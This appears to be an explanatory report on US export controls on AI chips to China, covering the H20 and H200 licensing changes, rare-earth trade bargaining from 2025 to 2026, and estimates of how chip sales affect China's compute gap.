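# Should US AI chip export controls be bargaining chips in trade talks with China?

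## What are the AI chip controls, and how have they changed since 2025?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, arguing that they would strengthen China's armed forces. Since 2025 it has loosened some of its controls, suspended some and tightened others while negotiating with Beijing over tariffs and rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The debate is over whether Washington can exchange chip controls for concessions or should treat them as security measures that are not negotiable.

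AI developers train and run their models on thousands of specialised chips linked together in data centres. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. A developer's supply of chips largely determines its computing power, or compute. Because so few firms can produce the best chips, a government with authority over those firms can influence who else gets them.

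### From list to licence

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

BIS defines types of product by their technical characteristics and gives each a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. The regulations then list the destinations for which products under each number need a licence. To ship there, a company applies to BIS, stating what it will send, to whom and for what use, and BIS decides together with other agencies. How BIS judges the application depends on the review policy for that kind of case. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses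 unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its facts.

Much of the change since 2025 has been in how the government reviews licence applications. The government can reverse its position on granting licences for a chip while keeping the chip on the control list and still requiring a licence to export it. The 2018 act lets BIS make such changes without the notice and public comment that most federal rules require.

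BIS can also act against particular organisations. Exporters need a licence to send controlled US goods to foreign organisations on its Entity List. In September 2025 BIS announced in its *News and Updates* that it was extending the list to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones (the affiliates rule). It suspended the rule that November as part of a truce with China. The agency can also tell a single company that one of its products now needs a licence, without publishing a rule.

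The United States imposed its first broad chip controls on October 7, 2022, covering advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration argued that China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the stated aim as restricting China's ability to obtain or make advanced chips, and its access to the computing and AI applications that depend on them.

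A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the technical thresholds. Licence requirements with a presumption of denial now applied to Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rule named anything China could do to have the controls lifted.

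### How the rules measure a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. Its basic unit is the multiply-accumulate, the step of neural-network arithmetic in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. TPP is twice the number of these steps that a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. Chip makers already count each step as two operations on their data sheets, so in practice:

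TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Two chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation have been at the centre of the dispute with China. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to meet earlier US limits, performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 148 × 16 gives a TPP of about 2,400. The unweakened H200 performs about 989 trillion, for a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's headline figure for the H200 is twice as high, at 1,979 trillion, because Nvidia assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data, a shortcut the TPP calculation excludes. Choosing a different precision also makes little difference to TPP. In 8-bit arithmetic, for example, the H200 does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP stays the same.

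The strictest category in the 2023 rule covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density is at least 5.92, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop companies getting round the limit by selling many small, efficient chips in place of one large one. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The H20 falls outside the strictest category because its large die, roughly 814 square millimetres, brings its density down to about 2.9. Its TPP is also just under 2,400, where a second, lower category begins.

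An H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H20. That ratio overstates the difference for some work because TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory. The H20 can move about 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H200 about 4,800. The H20 therefore comes much closer to the H200 when a trained model is answering users, because much of that time is spent fetching the model's parameters from memory.

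### The H20 and the H200 under the rules

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule blocked its earlier China-specific chips, and at first it could sell the H20 there without a licence. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence for the H20 and any other chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July 2025, although neither the chip nor the published thresholds had changed since April, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences and that sales could resume. The government soon asked for a share of the revenue.

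Allowing exports of the H200 was a larger step. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow shipments of the chip to approved customers in China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026, moved it from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS justified the change on security grounds, as necessary to secure the benefits of US leadership in AI. The rule does not mention tariffs or rare earths. On paper, the loosening is therefore as much a security measure as the restriction it replaced, and any evidence that it was part of a bargain has to come from outside the rule.

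The new policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within these limits. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also names, is just within them, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds the TPP limit, with the B200 at about 36,000. The chip must also have been on commercial sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

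Much of the rest is meant to protect American buyers. The exporter has to certify that supply in the United States is sufficient, that sales to China will not delay any US order, and that they will not divert foundry capacity from chips of similar or greater power for US users. Total shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the shipments to US customers for use in the United States. BIS measures both totals in TPP and counts US shipments from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If American customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau. The H20 would get almost no quota under this formula, because Nvidia made it for China and has shipped very few to US customers.

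Other conditions concern the use of the chips once they arrive:

- The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons uses, and that no military or listed party will get remote access to them.
- The Chinese buyer describes how it screens its customers and how it secures the site. The exporter passes this on to BIS, with a list of intended remote users from China and seven other jurisdictions, including Russia and Iran.
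- A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's authorisation.
- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States tests a sample from each shipment, on US soil, before export.

These safeguards differ considerably in strength. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is what the exporter claims, but not who will later use it in China. For that, BIS relies on the exporter's certification, and the exporter relies on what its customer has told it. BIS committed to checking the certifications routinely, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. It expected to receive about 100 more licence applications a year.

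The revised review policy covers only exports from the United States. Shipments to China from any third country still face a presumption of denial, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) noted that this route exposes them to a tariff that the administration raised at the same time on chips of the same performance.

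### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company can use chips without bringing them into China, either by buying them for a subsidiary in, say, Malaysia, or by renting time on a data centre there over the internet. BIS addressed purchases by subsidiaries in May 2026 and renting in November.

The May guidance concerns a licence requirement that dates from November 2023. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company itself is located. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that scheme, which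 left exporters room to doubt whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), a follow-up published on June 17, states that the guidance also covers servers and other products containing the chips.

BIS let data centres that had already received chips without the proper licence keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. For new purchases, a Chinese company can face stricter rules abroad than at home, because the January rule relaxed the policy only for users inside China and Macau. A supplier's application to sell it H200s in Shanghai can be reviewed on the merits, while an application to supply its subsidiary in Singapore faces a presumption of denial.

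Renting out computing power was harder to control because BIS had long held that it was not an export. The agency took that position on cloud computing in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The November 2026 rule keeps much of that position and restricts chip exports instead. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

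Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster between linked buildings. The control also applies after the chips are delivered. An operator that starts out with other customers and later rents above the threshold to Chinese ones needs a licence for the change. A customer below the threshold falls outside the new control, but leading laboratories train their models on tens of thousands of chips, far more than 760 H200s.

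In the same rule, BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers with a US parent are exempt, subject to reporting requirements. BIS also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS released the text of the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on publication on November 19, though press accounts have differed on the dates. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) described the rule's 90-day period as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Morrison Foerster instead reads the provision as applying to data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Those data centres have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on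 their way have a separate 30-day grace period.

BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also led the trade talks with China, so a department central to those talks now drafts export controls too.

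The administration has openly linked chip exports to investment in its dealings with the United Arab Emirates, a friendlier country than China. In July 2026 BIS approved licence-free shipments of advanced chips to the UAE government and certain companies there. In the same announcement, BIS said the UAE had renewed its commitment to make matching investments in American data infrastructure and had promised to prevent diversion of the chips.

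### What is permitted in December 2026

The export rules depend on the chip, its destination and who owns the buyer. A licence allows a sale but does not require Nvidia or its Chinese customers to go through with it.

| Transaction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 or similar chip, from the United States to a civilian user in China | Licence needed; case-by-case review if the exporter certifies the January 2026 conditions |
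| H20 to China | Licence needed since April 2025; within the January performance limits, but with almost no US sales to support a quota |
| More powerful chips, such as the B200, to China | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to China from a third country | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company outside China | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
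| Advanced chips for a foreign data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP | Licence needed since November 19, 2026; existing providers have until February 17, 2027 |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed since November 19, 2026, except for qualifying buyers with a US parent |
| Renting compute abroad to Chinese companies, at or below 12,000,000 TPP | Outside the November 2026 control |

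## Can security controls work as leverage, and what have they bought?

For decades the United States generally kept national-security export controls out of trade talks with China. Beijing had wanted them included for more than 40 years, according to Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official cited in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). In the summer of 2025, President Trump's negotiators began saying openly that the controls were part of the bargaining.

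### The case for trading

The argument for trading away chip controls starts from American dependence on Chinese rare earths. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and makers of cars, wind turbines and missiles need rare earths for high-performance magnets. If Beijing withholds export licences, factories elsewhere can run out of parts long before anyone opens a new refinery. Washington therefore needs something to offer, and The Japan Times (2025) described looser AI chip controls as one of China's biggest requests in recent years.

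The argument also depends on the US being able to relax some controls without giving up much. When the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent chip. On that view, a ban would only lose Nvidia sales and push customers towards its competitors. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called the H20 "a heavily deprecated chip".

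But China would have little reason to concede much for a chip that adds nothing to what it already has. If Beijing was willing to trade magnets for the H20, it presumably expected to benefit from the chip. The administration's position makes sense if China wanted more computing power soon and the United States wanted China to keep buying American chips.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a simpler justification in June 2025, after Washington had restricted several other exports in response to China's mineral controls. He said that if China wanted "to annoy us", the United States was strong enough "to annoy you back equally". Under this approach, the government imposes new controls to remove them later and can leave the older ones in place.

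### The case for refusing

Biden's officials rejected such exchanges. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing in August 2023, Chinese leaders asked her to reduce controls on technology with possible military uses. "Of course, I said no," she told reporters. "We don't negotiate on matters of national security" (McDonald, 2023, *Gina Raimondo's double message to China*). She did agree to exchange information about the controls, hoping this would improve compliance.

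Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the policy a "small yard, high fence," meaning strict limits on a few technologies with serious military uses and ordinary trade in most others. He told The Wire China (2026) that the H200 belonged "inside the yard" because a shortage of compute was China's biggest obstacle in frontier AI, and that the US was "essentially solving China's problem for it" by deciding to sell the chip.

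If officials restrict a chip because of what China's armed forces could do with it, a larger soybean order does not make the chip safer. Supporters of trading the controls can reply that the limits were never absolute. The Biden administration allowed H20 sales, as Lutnick pointed out, and every performance threshold reflects a judgement about how much risk to accept. That is true, but Beijing can impose a mineral embargo whenever it wants a better offer, so weighing a chip's risk against an embargo is different from weighing it against lost sales.

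Critics therefore expect that trading away one control will lead China to press for more. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official, wrote after the London talks of June 2025 that Washington had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and that China would keep pushing, according to TTNews' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*.

Refusing to trade away controls did not prevent Chinese pressure either. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration issued new chip controls, China banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Sullivan considers China's retaliation in those years manageable, and he attributes its limits partly to American restraint, which showed Beijing that Washington could escalate but was choosing not to. This is also leverage, though it relies on controls that Washington has not yet imposed.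 Sullivan blames the much harsher Chinese response of 2025 on Trump's 145 percent tariffs. He also conceded that his own administration "did not move fast enough or ambitiously enough" to reduce US dependence on Chinese rare earths. The Trump administration inherited that dependence, which makes trading controls attractive.

Padilla also asked why allies should impose export controls of their own, such as on chipmaking equipment, when the United States "is prepared to trade them away". The US controls depend on allied cooperation because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But allied manufacturers also need Chinese minerals, and may welcome a deal that maintains the supply.

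### ZTE, Huawei and the Meng case

Trump had mixed security measures with trade talks in his first term. In April 2018 BIS cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American components. ZTE had already admitted to illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea, and BIS found that it had then lied about disciplining the employees responsible. By early May the company had stopped its main operations. On May 13 Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to Thompson Hine (2018), a law firm.

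Under the settlement, ZTE paid $1 billion, placed another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted, for ten years, monitors chosen by the Commerce Department (2018). The penalties were severe, but they punished ZTE for breaking the law and gave the United States nothing on trade. China had reportedly offered to buy an extra $70 billion of American goods, while Trump was demanding a $200 billion cut in the trade deficit. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross denied that the offer and the settlement were connected. *US, China reach $1.4 bn ZTE deal* (Gillison, 2018) reported that William Reinsch, a trade expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found this "hard to believe" but noted that Ross had left Beijing with nothing. The first of Trump's new tariffs on Chinese goods took effect on July 6, a week before ZTE's ban ended.

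In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of US prosecutors, who accused her of deceiving banks about dealings that violated sanctions. The US and Canadian governments insisted that the case had nothing to do with trade, but Trump then told Reuters that he "would certainly intervene" if it helped to secure a trade deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump comments upend US approach to Huawei, trade talks* (2018) noted that this was awkward for Canada, which was holding Meng on the understanding that the charges were genuine. China had by then detained two Canadians, and it released them only in September 2021, when US prosecutors made a deal that let Meng go home.

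In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. Six weeks later, after meeting Xi in Osaka, Trump said American companies could sell to Huawei and that China would buy farm goods from a list he would supply. Chinese official media said only that Trump hoped China would buy more, according to BNN Bloomberg (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that the concession helped bring Chinese negotiators back to the talks. The two governments signed a limited trade deal in January 2020.

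Trump had given up less than it first appeared. The law firm Holland & Knight (2019) noted that more than two weeks after Osaka, BIS had taken no official action to remove Huawei from the list. Huawei stayed on the list, and BIS tightened the restrictions twice in 2020. CSIS's *Not Much of a Concession on Huawei* argued that the offer did no near-term damage to national security. The episode suggests that a vague and reversible promise can restart talks. ZTE is a weaker precedent for leverage because Washington lifted a crippling ban without getting a clear trade concession.

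### From Geneva to the H20

In April 2025, as Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in heat-resistant magnets. Tariffs reached 145 percent on Chinese goods and 125 percent on American ones before negotiators agreed in Geneva in May to lower them.

Washington soon accused Beijing of approving mineral exports more slowly than it had promised. Over the next few weeks the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet engine parts, nuclear materials and ethane, a natural gas component. It sometimes acted without telling the other agencies that normally take part in such decisions. Cadence, a design-software company, disclosed a government letter warning of an "unacceptable risk" that its products would be used for military purposes in China.

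The two sides met again in London in June. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said those talks were entirely about "getting to full compliance" with the Geneva agreement. By his account, the new controls helped obtain minerals that China had already promised in return for lower tariffs. In early July Washington lifted the software restrictions, only weeks after describing the risk as unacceptable. That reversal makes it harder to tell which of its later security findings it intends to keep.

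Mineral shipments did not return to normal at once. Bessent said on July 1 that magnet shipments were still below their early-April level, according to Creamer Media's *Bessent says US hopes to see China magnets flow at 'faster rate'* (2025). China had also eased its export limits for only six months, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Wccftech.

American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether AI chips were part of the London deal. On June 11 Bessent told a Senate subcommittee that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025). He cited the April restriction on the H20 as proof that the administration was getting tougher. TTNews reported the same week that Nvidia's high-end chips had not been up for negotiation in London.

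By July 15 the administration had agreed to license the H20, and Bessent called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Asked again about a quid pro quo, he said it was "all part of a mosaic". Lutnick said more directly that the United States had promised China it would resume selling the chips as part of "the magnets deal", according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). He repeated on July 23 that the United States had offered H20 sales in exchange for looser magnet restrictions, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported.

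Either the H20 came up in the negotiations and Bessent's answer to the Senate left it out, or officials attached it to the minerals deal afterwards. The statements are good evidence that the administration was willing to trade chip controls, but weaker evidence of what it received in return, because China had already agreed to supply magnets.

The talks also seem to have discouraged new controls. Tom's Hardware's *Trump eases China export restrictions to aid trade talks* relayed a Financial Times report that the administration had spent months telling BIS to avoid tough moves against China. If that is right, the restrictions that BIS would otherwise have imposed are part of what the US gave up for the negotiations.

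### The affiliates rule and Nexperia

On September 29, 2025, BIS announced the affiliates rule, which was meant to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The rule also applied to companies far from China.

One was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that modern cars use by the hundreds. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. On September 30 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, citing poor governance and the risk of losing important technology. Court documents later showed that US officials had warned the Dutch in June that the company would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption from the coming rule. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

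On October 4 China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. About 70 percent of the chips the company made in Europe went to China for packaging, so carmakers quickly ran short, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. Beijing later exempted civilian orders, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention on November 19. The fight over the company continued in February 2026, when an Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into its management and kept the chief executive suspended.

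For allies, the affair was a practical example of what Padilla had warned about. The Netherlands, whose cooperation on chipmaking machines Washington needs, faced a supply crisis partly because of an American rule. By the time the affected carmakers were getting chips again, Washington had suspended that rule in a bilateral deal with Beijing.

### The October truce

On October 9, 2025, China announced its broadest mineral controls so far. They covered five more rare earths, processing technology, and some battery and graphite products. They also applied to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as US chip rules apply to foreign products containing American technology. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Bessent offered a longer tariff pause if China dropped its plan, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Floats Longer-Term China Truce After Rare Earths Gambit* (2025).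 Greer told NBC News in *U.S. will 'neither be commanded nor controlled' by China* that his aim was "to be back to where we were a week ago".

Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of the month. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists these main commitments:

| Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspend the October 9 controls; issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Suspend the affiliates rule for one year |
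| Tariffs | Suspend retaliatory tariffs announced since March 4, 2025 | Cut fentanyl-related tariffs by 10 percentage points; keep higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended for a year |
| Fentanyl | Stop shipping certain precursor chemicals to North America | The tariff cut above |
| Shipping | Remove retaliatory measures and sanctions | Suspend measures against China's shipping and shipbuilding industries for one year |
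| Farm goods | Buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025, then 25 million a year through 2028 | None listed |
| Chip companies | End investigations of US firms; allow Nexperia's Chinese plants to resume trade | None listed |

The affiliates rule is the only export control among the American concessions, and it was a month old when the truce was reached. The White House's official list of American commitments does not mention AI chips. Trump decided to allow H200 sales in December, which may have been an unlisted concession for the truce.

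Supporters of leverage can point out that Washington gave up a new rule and some tariffs, and in return China suspended its October 9 controls and agreed to buy soybeans. Critics can answer that much of what China conceded was only three weeks old, and that China used it to remove a rule BIS considered necessary for security. Both descriptions fit the facts. Greer wanted to return to the position of early October, and the deal roughly did that for minerals.

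The White House went further, claiming that the general licences meant "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". But China's notices were narrower. Beijing kept the April 2025 licensing system for seven rare earths, so exporters still apply case by case. It also suspended only the second clause of its 2024 notice on mineral exports to the United States. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirmed that the first clause, which bans dual-use exports to American military users, stayed in force.

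Like China, the United States kept the measure it had suspended ready for use. BIS's Federal Register notice suspended the affiliates rule until November 9, 2026, and restored it automatically the next day unless BIS extended the suspension.

### Summits and short extensions in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing summit, Greer returned to the older position. "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting," he said in Bloomberg's *Greer* (2026), adding that it was for China to decide whether its companies bought the H200. Yet The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* cites a Reuters report that Washington had cleared H200 sales to several Chinese firms after the leaders met. The timing suggests an exchange but does not prove one. Bessent's reversal in 2025 is a reason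 not to treat an official denial as final.

On November 9, 2026, a day before the truce was due to expire, the two governments extended it to January 10, 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) described China's part of the extension as preserving some of the 2025 deal while the two sides negotiated a lasting one.

A week later, BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres. China's Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and contrary to the understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry asked Washington to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if it insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*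 (2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule and said America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

The rule took effect on November 19 anyway. Five days later, after the Shenzhen summit, China extended its other mineral suspension, which covers gallium, germanium and antimony. The extension runs from November 28, 2026 to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), which cites the Commerce Ministry, though some reports gave it the same expiry date as the truce. The two suspensions end on different dates because China added two months to each, and the first had been due to end on November 10 and the other on November 27.

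| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licensing of seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider rare-earth, battery and superhard-material controls (October 2025) | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Near-ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US; stricter graphite checks (2024) | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (2024) | In force |

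Washington has so far tightened a chip control without losing the truce, which suggests that a new restriction need not bring an immediate mineral cut-off. But both Chinese suspensions expire before February 17, when foreign data centres already serving large Chinese customers will need licences under the new rule. Beijing can respond before then simply by letting the suspensions lapse.

Washington can likewise restore the affiliates rule or stop licensing the H200, but it cannot recall chips that Nvidia has delivered, which will keep working for years. Manufacturers use up the minerals China ships and soon need more. Trading chips for access to minerals therefore gives China lasting equipment in return for a supply it can interrupt again. The exchange looks better for the United States if companies build stockpiles and refineries outside China while the minerals are available. Sullivan said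 in March 2026 that the Trump administration had taken good steps in that direction, but not with the speed or ambition required.

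## Do H20 and H200 sales narrow China's compute gap or keep it dependent on Nvidia?

How much Washington gives up by trading away a chip control depends on how the chips affect China's AI development. Supporters of sales predict that American chips will keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and hold back Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Opponents predict that the chips will let China train and run AI models that it otherwise lacks the computing power for. They can both be partly right, because a chip can keep a company dependent on Nvidia's software while adding to its computing power.

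### Selling to keep China dependent

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". He was referring largely to dependence on software. Developers write code for Nvidia's chips using a set of tools called CUDA, and must rework it before it runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips, which use a less mature system called CANN.

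Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had been making a similar case. In May 2025 he called the controls "a failure" and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He also argued that sales in China help pay for research in the United States. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that selling China a weaker Nvidia chip could stop Huawei from taking the whole Chinese market and using the profits to compete abroad. Nvidia stood to earn billions from the policy, but its motives don't determine whether the argument about software is right.

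There is some evidence that sales keep China dependent on Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (updated in September 2026) recounts how the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI adds that this could change, because developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to use Ascend, and the faults they find help Huawei improve CANN, its software for those chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are starting to be used for training.

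The claim about Huawei's revenue is weaker, because Huawei can probably sell nearly all the chips it makes in 2026. Nvidia can take sales from Huawei only if Huawei has chips to spare, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, currently limits how many it can make. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. American competition might still push down Huawei's prices, and it would matter more once China produces enough memory.

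Some critics doubt that the controls work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that his "instinct" was that they didn't, because the government might restrict the wrong thing and China might build its own factories or find other workarounds. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that Beijing wants its companies to buy domestic chips even if they are worse, so the American ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted". ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) notes that China told its firms to stop buying Nvidia products in September 2025, the month after Washington cleared the H20.

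That is a good reason to doubt that a ban hurts Huawei. It is also a problem for Lutnick's plan, because a government that can forbid purchases can stop its companies from becoming dependent on Nvidia.

### Every chip adds to the total

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips, and that export controls could decide whether China got them. A year later, at Davos, he compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, since it competes with Chinese developers and needs the same chips.

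The H20 drew a similar protest in July 2025, when twenty national-security experts and former officials wrote to Lutnick calling the decision to resume sales a "strategic misstep". The signatories included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They stressed that the H20, though weaker at training, is very good at inference, which means running a trained model.

The administration defended H200 sales by saying that the H200 is an old chip. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* calls this defence "strategic obsolescence", meaning that the United States sells obsolete but powerful chips and keeps the best for itself. ITIF likewise noted that the H200's Hopper architecture dates from 2022 and that Nvidia has since moved on to Blackwell.

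But a developer can make up for older chips by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) calculated that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build training supercomputers as powerful as American ones for about 50 percent more. It found the H200 and Blackwell almost equally cost-effective for many inference tasks. When it was published in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. Blackwell has become much more common since, and its advantage grows as developers learn to use 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips can't perform directly.

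The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the number of chips sold mattered most, because a few hundred thousand H200s would have a very different effect from several million.

### What the estimates assume

The Institute for Progress compared how much new compute the United States and China would each get from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. Unlimited H200 exports would cut that lead to between about 1.2 times and 6.7 times. The result depends on how much China buys and on whether American developers make full use of 4-bit arithmetic.

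In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Nvidia would export three million H200s to China in 2026. Even with a deliberately high forecast of two million Huawei chips that year, he found that the imports would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Neither scenario matches the rule that BIS issued in January 2026, which caps exports of a chip at half of its US shipments. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that Nvidia had sold around two million H200s in the United States, which would allow about one million to go to China. In March 2026, the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* put the limit at 787,000 to one million.

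| Estimate | H200 exports | Chinese production in 2026 | Smuggling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, December 2025 | Unlimited | 1–2% of US production | None in the baseline; some Blackwells in the export scenarios | US lead in new compute falls from 21–49 times to about 1.2–6.7 times |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 3 million in 2026 | 2 million Huawei chips | Not counted | More compute than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 |
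| Institute for Progress, March 2026 | Up to 1 million | About a quarter of the exported compute | Not counted | Imports worth four times domestic output |
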